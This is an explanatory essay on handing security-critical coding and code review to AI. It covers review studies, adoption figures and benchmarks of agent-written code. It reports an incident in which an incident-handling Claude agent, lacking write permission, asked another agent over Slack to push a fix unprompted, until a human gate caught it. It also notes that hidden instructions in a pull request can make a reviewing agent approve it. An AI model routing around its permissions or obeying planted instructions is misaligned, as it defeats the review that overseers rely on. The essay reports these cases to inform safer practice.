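# Replacing human engineers with AI in security-critical software

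## Security-critical code and the people who make it

Replacing human engineers with AI in security-critical software means giving AI systems some or all of the work of writing, checking and maintaining the code that attackers most want to break. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes how quickly coding changed at the company. Until 2023, people there wrote code on laptops as they would anywhere else. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until a programming task is done. By 2026, such agents could delegate hours of work to other agents.

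### What counts as security-critical

Security-critical code is code whose failure lets someone read, change or stop what they should not. For example, if login code accepts a wrong password, a stranger gets into the account. If encryption code picks predictable keys, an eavesdropper can read the messages. A sandbox isolates untrusted programs running in a browser or on a server, and a flaw in a browser's sandbox can let a web page reach the rest of the computer.

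Other security-critical code looks harmless until something goes wrong. Log4j is a Java library that writes messages to a log. In December 2021 the public learned that if a message contained a certain kind of address, the library would fetch code from that address and run it. Anyone who could get such a message into the log, for instance by typing it into a search box, could take over the server.

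A build script, which turns source files into a finished program, can compromise a customer's machine without ever running on it. In 2024 an attacker who had spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux, used the build process to plant a back door in the finished library. The remote-login server loads that library on some systems. A configuration file, even one that contains only settings, can also create a security risk, because one line that marks a storage folder as public exposes every document in it.

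The logging library, the build script and the configuration file all meet the definition, because it depends on what a failure would allow. A file's name or purpose is not enough to tell whether it qualifies. The category tends to include everything, because the parts of a program usually run with the same privileges, and a flaw in almost any of them can do damage if an outsider can reach it. Engineers therefore sort code into risk tiers, which are ranked by the harm a flaw could do and determine the checks a change must pass. That sorting is also a judgement, and people get it wrong. Before December 2021, for example, few teams would have put a logging library in the top tier.

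### A flaw in five lines

Suppose a website stores private documents for its customers. When a customer clicks on a file, the browser requests an address that ends in the file's number, and this Python function responds:

```python
@app.get("/files/<int:file_id>")
@login_required
def download(file_id):
    record = db.get_file(file_id)
    return send_file(record.path)
```

The second line turns away anyone who has not logged in. The function then looks up the file by its number and sends it. At no point does it compare the file's owner with the person asking. Alice, whose own file is number 1041, can change the address to end in 1042 and receive Bob's tax return, and a short script could work through every number and copy the whole store. The repair is two lines between the lookup and the sending:

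```python
    if record.owner_id != current_user.id:
        abort(404)
```

The missing check is a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use to break a security rule. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types, lists it as CWE-639, authorisation bypass through user-controlled key. The key here is the file number, which the user controls because it appears in the address bar.

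Each of the five lines works as intended. The function is unsafe because one customer must never read another's files, and that rule appears nowhere in it. The same five lines would be correct on a company intranet where every employee may open every document.

In most teams, a function like this reaches the live site through a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that its author submits for checking. In code review, someone or something other than the author reads the change before anyone merges it into the shared code. Teams also run tests and static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known flaw patterns without running it. A static analyser might flag a password typed into the source, or text from a web form that flows straight into a database command.

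### The jobs people do

"Removing the human factor" from this process could mean several things, because people do at least six jobs in it.

Somebody decides what must never happen, and this becomes part of the specification, which also states what the program must do. For the download function, the important part fits in a sentence. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, gives nearly the same sentence, "user A can never read user B's data", as an example of the rules Anthropic tests for. Somebody then writes the code, and somebody else reviews it. Human approval is a separate step, in which a named person decides to let the change through, whether or not that person has read the code. Once the site is live, an operator watches it and may notice that one account has requested ten thousand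 files in numerical order. Repairing the download function then means adding the two lines, working out whose files have leaked, and looking for the same mistake elsewhere.

A company can automate any of these jobs without automating the others. Anthropic uses AI even in planning. Clinton describes a tool that reads the design document for a new project, looks for likely vulnerabilities and suggests remedies. Teams may approve their own project if Claude rates the risk as low enough. In operations, when an alert goes off, Claude reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes the incident report and sometimes drafts a fix, but it has no permission to deploy the fix.

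Keeping the jobs separate is harder in practice. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, the agent that handled incidents, which could not write code, messaged a second Claude agent that could. Without being told to, it asked the second agent over Slack to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt, and Clinton concluded that an agent's permissions have to be assessed together with those of every other agent it can reach.

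AI also changes who writes and deploys code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study of its own workforce in which managers doubled the number of code changes they committed, and other staff outside engineering wrote and deployed more code. The person behind an AI-written change may therefore never have had to think about file ownership. In the same study, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, so human attention was still in short supply even at a company that has automated this aggressively.

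Anyone who claims that AI makes software safer, or less safe, needs to say which job the AI is doing. An AI that never forgets an ownership check when writing code would clearly be better than a tired engineer. Deciding who should be able to read which files is a different job, and good results at writing code would be weak evidence that an AI does it well.

### Four arrangements

Companies have gone furthest in replacing engineers with AI for writing and reviewing code. They use four arrangements, ordered here by how much of the code people read.

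| Arrangement | Who writes the code | Who reads a change before it merges | When a person could notice the missing ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, a person writes | A person, who accepts or rejects fragments | Another person | While writing, and again in review |
| AI writes, a person reviews | A coding agent | A person | In review |
| AI writes and reviews, people sample | A coding agent | Other AI systems, with people reading a selection | If the change falls into the selection |
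| Nobody reads the code | A coding agent | No person; automatic checks decide | When setting the rules and tests, or after a leak |

Every row can still include human approval, because a person can approve a change without reading any of it. So "a human approves every change" is a much weaker assurance than it sounds.

One company may use several arrangements at once. According to Clinton, Anthropic keeps human review for regulated or "truly critical" code and has people read a risk-weighted sample of the other code its AI reviewers approve. He also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. A few teams use the arrangement in the last row, including one that forbids its engineers to read the code.

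In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that once AI-written code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code entirely and only review what AI writes. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will limit the pace of everything else. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

### How much code AI now writes

Anthropic has also published the most carefully defined adoption figure. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged to production, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the records have gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders had earlier put the share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental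 code.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a public share sale, on October 26, 2026. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company told the regulator that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also does not give the proportion that reaches production without human changes. The increase from the earlier figure of 80% may reflect a real rise, a change of unit, or both.

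Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of all new code at the company was AI-generated in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives an earlier figure of 25% for October 2024. Pichai did not define "AI-generated", so a line that an engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool may count the same as a file that an agent wrote alone. He also wrote that engineers "approved" the code, which The Decoder paraphrased as developers having reviewed it. Google's engineers may well read all of it, but approval alone does not establish that they do.

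These percentages are also a poor guide to how much human work has gone away, because total output has grown so much. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be about 1.6 times the entire 2024 output. This estimate is rough, because some of the remainder is machine-generated and one employee reported having written no code for about five months. Still, the share written by AI can rise steeply without a matching fall in what people write. According to the prospectus, the code contributed per engineer per day in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. When Anthropic published the earlier eightfold figure, it warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For security, the volume may matter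 more than the percentage, since someone or something has to check all of the code.

Data from outside the AI laboratories is patchier. The Russian technology company Yandex reported that its engineers created 90% of new lines of code with the help of AI in November 2026 (Sostav, *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*, 2026). The 1,149 respondents to a survey by Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites that survey alongside Google's claim and notes that the share across the industry remains unmeasured.

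Nearly all developers who answer surveys use AI tools. JetBrains, which sells programming software, collected 28,945 responses for its 2026 survey, and 96% of the working developers among the respondents used at least one AI tool on the job, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). More than half of those who used coding agents had used them for over 60% of their development tasks in the past month. However, 58% reported spending more time reviewing AI output, which offset some of the speed gained.

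All of these figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI models or programming tools. None of them measures the share of security-critical code that AI writes. That share could be much higher or lower than the reported figures, because the lines that enforce security rules are a small part of most programs. If AI wrote 80% of the lines in a codebase, it might have written all of the ownership checks or none of them. The closest evidence is Clinton's account, which covers who reviews and approves Anthropic's most sensitive code but gives no figure for who writes it.

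## What human code review catches, and the argument for ending it

Code review began as a much heavier procedure than today's pull request. In 1976 Michael Fagan published a method for inspecting code at IBM with six stages: planning, an overview, preparation, an inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, estimates that this method takes up to three per cent of a project's total effort. Most organisations now use a lighter process without meetings, in which a colleague reads the change on a screen when they have time. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) note in *Less is More* that this process lacks the structure that kept inspections reliable, and that its results are less predictable.

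Research at Microsoft suggests that the lighter process finds relatively few defects. Bacchelli and Bird reported in 2013 that developers at the company reviewed code largely to find defects, but most of their comments were about style, small improvements and questions about the author's intent. Two years later, Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that code reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs". Monperrus interprets "bugs" here as deep logic errors, and reports that Czerwonka and colleagues saw the main value of review as spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

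*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concern potential security flaws. It takes the figure from *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016). Comments alone can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. Chromium's reviewers may have missed many flaws, or there may have been few to find.

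The reviewers may also have been looking for things other than security. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on in review, only nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it.

### Planted flaws

Researchers measure detection by planting flaws in code and asking developers to review it. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Some of the vulnerabilities let a visitor's text run as a database command (SQL injection). Others let an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser, or let a hostile site send requests in a logged-in user's name. Nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

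Two later experiments at the University of Zurich tested whether developers miss flaws because they lack the knowledge or because they are thinking about something else. In 2021, researchers asked 146 participants to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Some received a version with an SQL injection vulnerability, and the others received one that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a negative number worked in the user's favour. After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

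In a 2022 experiment, 150 participants reviewed website registration code that had two flaws. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly. One group received ordinary review instructions, and another received instructions to look for security problems.

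| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a prompt about security |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked quantity (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password written to a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The second column of results means slightly different things in the two experiments. The 2021 figure includes everyone who found the flaw on their first or second look, while the 2022 figure is for a separate group who had the instruction from the start.

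Across both flaws, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is a very large effect for one sentence of guidance. *Less is More* states that developers became eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Two further groups also received a security checklist, one with 22 items and the other with only the seven relevant to the change. Neither checklist improved detection significantly.

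Attention explains only part of the failure. In the 2021 experiment, 60 of the 146 participants never found their vulnerability, even after the warning, and 45 of those 60 had the unchecked quantity. SQL injection has a recognisable pattern that textbooks cover, but a reviewer has to imagine someone typing a negative number to spot the unchecked quantity. The missing ownership check in the download function is probably more like the unchecked quantity, since each line looks normal and the reviewer has to think of Alice asking for Bob's file.

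The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, with no product at stake. Engineers who know their own system might do better, or they might do worse if twenty other changes were waiting for review. Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs, and a study of Chromium that contradicts the supposed benefit of more reviews and more reviewers. Human review seems to catch some vulnerabilities, but far fewer when nobody has asked the reviewer to look for them.

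### The XZ back door

The back door in XZ Utils got past people even though no reviewer misread a change. By 2024 the attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had become a co-maintainer who could merge changes and publish releases. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, had pressed the original maintainer to share control. The attacker hid the malicious code in binary files that looked like test data for the compressor. The script that started unpacking it was in the release archives that Linux distributions download, but not in the project's public repository. Someone who read every change in the repository would have seen some odd test files but not the script.

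Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in March 2024. While running speed tests, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to the compression library and published his findings. The compromised versions had reached development releases of several Linux distributions, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

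Freund wasn't reviewing XZ Utils, so defenders of human review can't claim this as a success, and a less curious engineer might have ignored a half-second delay. An AI agent that read only the repository would have missed the same script, so the case doesn't show that an AI reviewer would have done better either. An agent could compare every release archive with the repository, but so could a short program, and somebody would first have had to think of asking for the comparison. Freund found the problem because he investigated something that no step in the process required him to check. Handing review to AI doesn't directly remove that kind of investigation, but a company may get less of it if fewer people work closely enough with its software to notice strange behavior.

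### Monperrus's case against human review

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, starts from the poor record of human reviewers and argues that coding agents should replace them for most changes. He claims that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost and higher volume, that people required to review agents' code provide no real assurance and can't keep up, and that the cost of mandatory human review now exceeds its benefit for routine changes. His paper draws on existing research and, as he acknowledges, presents no new empirical study.

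He takes the goals of review from Bacchelli and Bird: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Software has enforced many style rules for years, so that part of the first claim is easy to accept.

For defects, Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. In roughly two years, the best agents went from resolving under 2% of its tasks to over 70%. Each task describes the problem, and the project's tests check the fix. A reviewer instead receives a change that appears to work and has to spot any problem unaided. High scores are therefore good evidence that agents can fix known problems, but weaker evidence that they would notice a missing ownership check. Monperrus also cites a test closer to a reviewer's job, in which a model wrote review comments at least comparable to those of trained reviewers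 on a significant part of the test set.

On security, he argues that models that introduce common weaknesses when they write code can also search for them systematically. The human results make this more plausible, since an AI reviewer that caught the logged password one time in ten would have outperformed the developers who received no security instructions. But that is a very low bar. Asking human reviewers to look for vulnerabilities costs a company almost nothing and raised detection of that flaw to 46%, so the fair comparison is between an AI reviewer and a person given that instruction.

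The claim is least convincing for knowledge and awareness. Agents can write an explanation of every change, but the explanations spread knowledge only if somebody reads them. Monperrus himself accepts that teams may lose informal conversations, and he suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

### Whether people add anything to agent-written code

Monperrus's claim about assurance depends on how people review agent-written code. He expects them to approve it because it looks correct, the tests pass, and proper scrutiny would take too much effort. He cites Czerwonka's 2015 paper for this, but it predates coding agents and can't show how people review agents' output. If reviewers miss deep errors in agent-written code, they probably missed them in their colleagues' code too. That would be a reason to doubt code review in general, rather than a particular reason to stop reviewing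 once agents write the code.

"No genuine assurance" also goes too far. Developers who knew they were looking for security problems found about half of the planted flaws in the 2022 experiment. That is poor protection if human review is the only check, but a company can also run an AI reviewer, and human review then helps whenever the person catches a flaw the AI reviewer missed. Likewise, an AI reviewer helps when it catches a flaw the AI author missed, but the two may make the same mistakes.

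Practitioners disagree about how agent-written code affects a reviewer's attention. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, had language models label a sample of 3,100, and used the results to build a theory of how AI affects review. Some writers in the sample reported that polished code lowered their guard. One warned that login code "looks correct" to anyone who isn't thinking like an attacker. Others had become suspicious and read every line as if an overconfident junior had written it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a team's expertise and the way it organises review, rather than AI, determine whether review improves or deteriorates. They offer this as a theory to test. Their material is opinion, some of it possibly written by language models, and vocal early adopters are over-represented.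 Still, the theory fits the Zurich finding that a reviewer's frame of mind has a large effect on what they catch.

### Ten engineers and 24,000 lines

Monperrus has a stronger argument when he says that human review doesn't scale. Suppose a team has ten engineers who can each carefully read 400 lines a day, or 4,000 in total. If the team produces 3,000 lines a day, they can read everything. If output then rises eightfold, as it did per engineer at Anthropic, the team produces 24,000 lines a day and 83% goes unread. To read everything, the company would need sixty engineers, or each of the ten would have to read 2,400 lines a day.

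These numbers are only illustrative, and how much security the team loses depends on what people read and how, not just on the size of the gap. Suppose the team reads one line in six at random, looking specifically for security problems. At the detection rates from the 2022 experiment, it would catch about 8% of flaws like the logged password (a sixth of 46%), compared with 3% when it read everything without thinking about security. For flaws like the MD5 one, it would catch 10% with the security-focused sample, compared with 21% with the full reading. If the team knew which sixth contained the dangerous code, it would catch 46% of the password flaws and 61% of the MD5 flaws.

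Choosing the right code to review therefore matters more than reviewing a lot of it, and the choice depends on the risk tiers. If a tenth of the new code were security-critical, ten engineers could read those 2,400 lines a day with time to spare. But identifying that code is difficult, as Log4j showed.

A company could also limit how much code it writes. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on the effects of faster coding, describes how the open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust. The essay compares an overloaded project to any queue in which work arrives faster than people can handle it. For the ten engineers, a limit of 4,000 lines a day would still allow a third more output than before. Monperrus treats human review as a constraint that companies will want to remove. Many will remove it, but that is a commercial choice. A company could accept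 slower growth in the parts of its software that attackers care about and let agents write freely elsewhere.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business software company through such a change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

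Output per developer approximately doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled around 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they adopted the tools, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that the tools raised output by a factor of about 1.5.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

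| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests grew so much, these percentages imply that people commented on about two-thirds more of them than before, while the company let through roughly nine times as many with no human review at all. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it, but the records can't distinguish those approvals from quick clicks.

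This supports Monperrus's argument about scale, at least for a company that insists on doubling its output, but it gives less support to his argument about rubber-stamping. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to receive a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. People at this company seem to have reviewed AI-authored changes at least as carefully as others, while the growing volume left less attention for each change.

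Evidence from one company can't establish how review works elsewhere, and this company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its developers' spending on the tools. Evidence from public code on GitHub is conflicting. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-authored pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-authored ones. However, for 40.1% of the agent-authored changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. Independent review of agent code looks either better or worse than review of human code, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

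Other studies of public projects also conflict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents and found that changes from four of them drew more comments on average than human changes, although changes from all five merged faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It found that the review rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. People clearly leave some agent-written code unread, but these studies don't support the general claim that they approve it with less scrutiny than other code.

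### Why flat revert rates don't show flat security

He and colleagues also looked for signs that quality had fallen. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and the share was no higher among developers who adopted AI. After an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

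The revert rate is much weaker evidence about security, because a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. If new code stops customers from logging in, the company will hear about it within minutes. The download function with no ownership check gives every customer the file they ask for, so nobody has a reason to complain. The flaw becomes visible when someone exploits it or looks for it. The dangerous feature in Log4j was in public code for about eight years before December 2021, and measured by revert rate it would have counted as a success that whole time.

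Even a flaw that somebody discovers may not show up in this measure. Once other code depends on a feature, engineers usually repair it with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The repair to the download function, for example, would be a pull request labelled as a bug fix. At the company's April 2026 level of usage, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times. Without records of what each fix was for, He and colleagues can't say whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones.

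The measure also has statistical weaknesses. If the total number of changes grows, the number of bad ones can grow while the revert rate stays flat, and an attacker needs only one bad change. Changes with the AI label may also have been safer to begin with, since the label wasn't assigned at random. He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability. To find out whether security changed, researchers would need to have experts examine samples of code from before and after, or count vulnerabilities over several years, adjusting for how hard people had searched for them.

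### When a human reading still pays

Monperrus's last claim is that human review no longer catches enough defects to justify the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and changes often wait a day or more for a response. As agents find more defects, he argues, fewer remain for people to catch, but reading a change still takes a person just as long.

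His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but he doesn't estimate how many flaws people still catch after an agent has reviewed the code, or what those flaws would have cost. Both figures could differ enormously between kinds of code. Suppose a day of careful human review costs a company $1,000. If a flaw the agent missed in an internal tool would cost $10,000, the reviewer has to catch one every ten days to break even. If a flaw in the login system would cost $1 million, one every thousand days is enough. The amounts are invented, but they show how human review could cost more than it saves on most pull requests and still be well worth the money on a few.

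He also describes agent reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but language models can give different answers to the same question. To reduce missed defects, Monperrus proposes running several independent agents and requiring them to agree. That may well be worth doing, but it costs more and produces more disputed findings to resolve. He accepts that an attacker can hide instructions in a pull request to make a reviewing agent approve it, and that no defence fully solves this. Attackers can deceive people too, as the XZ case showed, but trying a hidden instruction takes much less effort.

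Monperrus would still keep human oversight for long-lived architectural decisions, for security-critical paths in regulated systems, and for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. For security-critical code, the last exception could be very broad. If nobody has written down that one customer must never read another's files, that exception covers the download function, and an agent that doesn't know the rule may not realise it should ask for help.

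The exception for regulated systems, by contrast, may be too narrow. Volunteers maintained Log4j and XZ Utils, and no regulator checked their changes, although regulated companies depended on the code. Anthropic also keeps human review for critical code that isn't regulated, which is more sensible, provided that someone recognises such code before it is merged.

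## How secure the code written by AI agents is

How closely reviewers need to check a change depends partly on how often its author makes dangerous mistakes. Some researchers measure this for coding agents by giving them a programming task and attacking the code they write. Others scan code that agents have already contributed to public projects. Their results differ widely, partly because each method detects only certain kinds of flaw.

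### Working code and secure code

TemplateForge is a small web application used as a task in AutoBaxBench, a benchmark for the security of AI-written code. Users of the application store templates, such as form letters, and fill in the blanks when they need a copy. They can also import a template from the server by entering a file path. The simplest implementation opens whatever path the user enters. This works, but it also lets a user read any passwords in a configuration file by entering that file's path.

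The safe and unsafe versions of the code behave identically when a user requests a real template, so a security benchmark needs two sets of tests. Functional tests make ordinary requests and compare the responses with the specification. Exploits then attack the same program. One exploit in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) requests forbidden paths in several disguised forms and succeeds if the application reads a marker file that the researchers planted outside the permitted folder. Other exploits try SQL injection, request another user's data, or look for passwords stored as plain text.

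An attempt at the task scores one if the program passes every functional test and resists every exploit, and zero otherwise. An agent's score is the average over all its attempts, which is the share of its programs that are both correct and secure. If an agent builds TemplateForge ten times, and eight of the programs work and five of those eight resist every exploit, its score is 50%. Scoring security alone would reward an agent for delivering an empty program, which nobody can exploit.

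The combined score also doesn't distinguish insecure programs from broken ones. An agent scores 50% if it delivers ten working programs, five of them exploitable, or if it delivers five safe programs and five that crash on launch. The exploitable programs are more dangerous because a team may well ship them, whereas it will notice the crashes.

A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands every exploit in the benchmark may still be unsafe, because a real attacker can try attacks outside the benchmark's fixed list. The backend tests in this study cover seven weakness types, so an application that gave its users guessable session keys could pass them all. One flaw can also hide another. In one application, a missing permission check already exposed the data that a different exploit targeted, and that exploit reported nothing although the code contained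 both flaws. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on security.

### Tests of single functions

Research on the security of AI-written code began with autocomplete tools. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot security-relevant programming scenarios, and about 40% of its completions were vulnerable (reported in Kraishan, 2026, *Not All Agents Are Equal*). In 2022, Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code and felt more confident that it was secure (reported in Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-chat*). Sandoval and colleagues also ran a user study that year, and Kraishan describes the two user studies' conclusions as partly conflicting. None of this work involved a tool that could explore a repository and test its own code.

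The longest-running series of tests comes from Veracode, a company that sells software for finding vulnerabilities. Its researchers give a model the start of a function and a comment describing what the function should do, with no mention of security. They then run Veracode's own static analyser on the code the model writes. The test set has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weakness types.

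Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 55%, about the same as two years earlier. The average was 56% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), which added 11 new models in the summer. Six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in that round at 68%, down from the 72% that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini reached on the same 80 tasks in Veracode's October 2025 round.

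The average conceals a sharp split between weakness types in the spring results:

| Weakness type | What goes wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | The code uses an outdated algorithm | 86% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | User input runs as a database command | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | User input runs as a script in someone's browser | 15% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | User input forges entries in a log file | 13% |

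A model that always avoided SQL injection and weak cryptography but always failed on cross-site scripting and log injection would score 50%. That may be why so many models score just above 50%. A flat average could therefore reflect persistent failure on two weaknesses, and it doesn't establish that models have stopped improving at security in general. The rates for the four weaknesses also average 49%, below the headline 55%, although each has the same number of tasks. Veracode doesn't explain this difference in its update.

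The failures on cross-site scripting and log injection are hard to interpret because each task is a single function. In a real application, the page template or the logging library might make the input harmless before it reaches a browser or a log file. A scanner that examines the function alone will still flag it, so only some of the flagged functions would be dangerous in use.

Veracode's claim that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities goes well beyond its evidence. Veracode chose only tasks where the function could be written insecurely, which isn't true of most functions. The tests check that the code is syntactically valid but not that it works. They also leave out permission checks, memory errors and isolation, which much security-critical code has to handle.

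*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) is a smaller scanner-based study with similar limits. It tested four Claude models on 26 Python tasks prone to common security weaknesses. The share of first drafts with no scanner findings ranged from 31% for Haiku 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.8. When the models tried to repair their code, 15 to 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of finding.

### Agents that copy their surroundings

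When agents write a function, they usually search the repository for similar code, read it and try to match it. To test whether this spreads vulnerabilities, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

In the first experiment, agents had to build a complete web application from a specification. The 96 tasks came from 24 applications, each in four web frameworks. The project folder held up to five finished applications, which the agent could read but didn't need. In some runs, these applications had vulnerabilities of types that could also occur in the new one. In others, the researchers had fixed those vulnerabilities, and in a third condition the folder held no finished applications. The researchers tested GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with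 three attempts at each task.

The second experiment used real C and C++ code from five open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg. C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory it has set aside, which can crash it or give an attacker control. The researchers found places where such a flaw had once existed, removed the surrounding lines and asked the agent to rewrite them from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the repository either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input that had triggered the original flaw. If the program crashed, the new code was vulnerable. The experiment used 20 pairs of tasks, with five attempts at each, and added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the other three models.

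| Change in the share of correct and secure solutions | Web applications | C and C++ code |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure neighbours instead of none | 3.4 points lower | No such condition |
| Secure neighbours instead of none | 4.4 points higher | No such condition |
| Average gap between secure and insecure surroundings | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |
| Largest gap (GPT-5.6 Sol in both) | 12.5 points | 49.0 points |

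Every model did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure C and C++ code in 91 of 100 attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42 of 100 when it wasn't. The declines were much smaller for web applications. A fall of 3.4 percentage points is about ten of the 288 applications that each model wrote in each condition, although all three models did worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the C and C++ tasks because agents had to understand the surrounding code to complete them.

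Agents copied specific insecure patterns from the neighbouring applications rather than writing less secure code overall. When those applications had only vulnerabilities that couldn't occur in the new application, the new application's security barely changed.

The 35-point gap applies only to code that has similar code elsewhere in the repository. The researchers started with 1,507 known vulnerabilities, of which 804 had a fix confined to one function. Of those, 253, or just under a third, had sufficiently similar code nearby. The test of correctness was also weak. A C or C++ solution counted as correct if the project built, so code that compiled and did the wrong thing without crashing would have passed.

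Some models may also have memorized the original code, which is public. GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling it in 64% of its reasoning records, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve it in half of its runs but had no network access. Memorization could have raised the scores in both kinds of surroundings, but it can't easily explain the gap between them because the task was the same.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues provide strong evidence that agents reproduce flaws already in a codebase. They can't show whether agents do this more than human engineers, who also copy from nearby files, because Sun and colleagues didn't give the tasks to humans.

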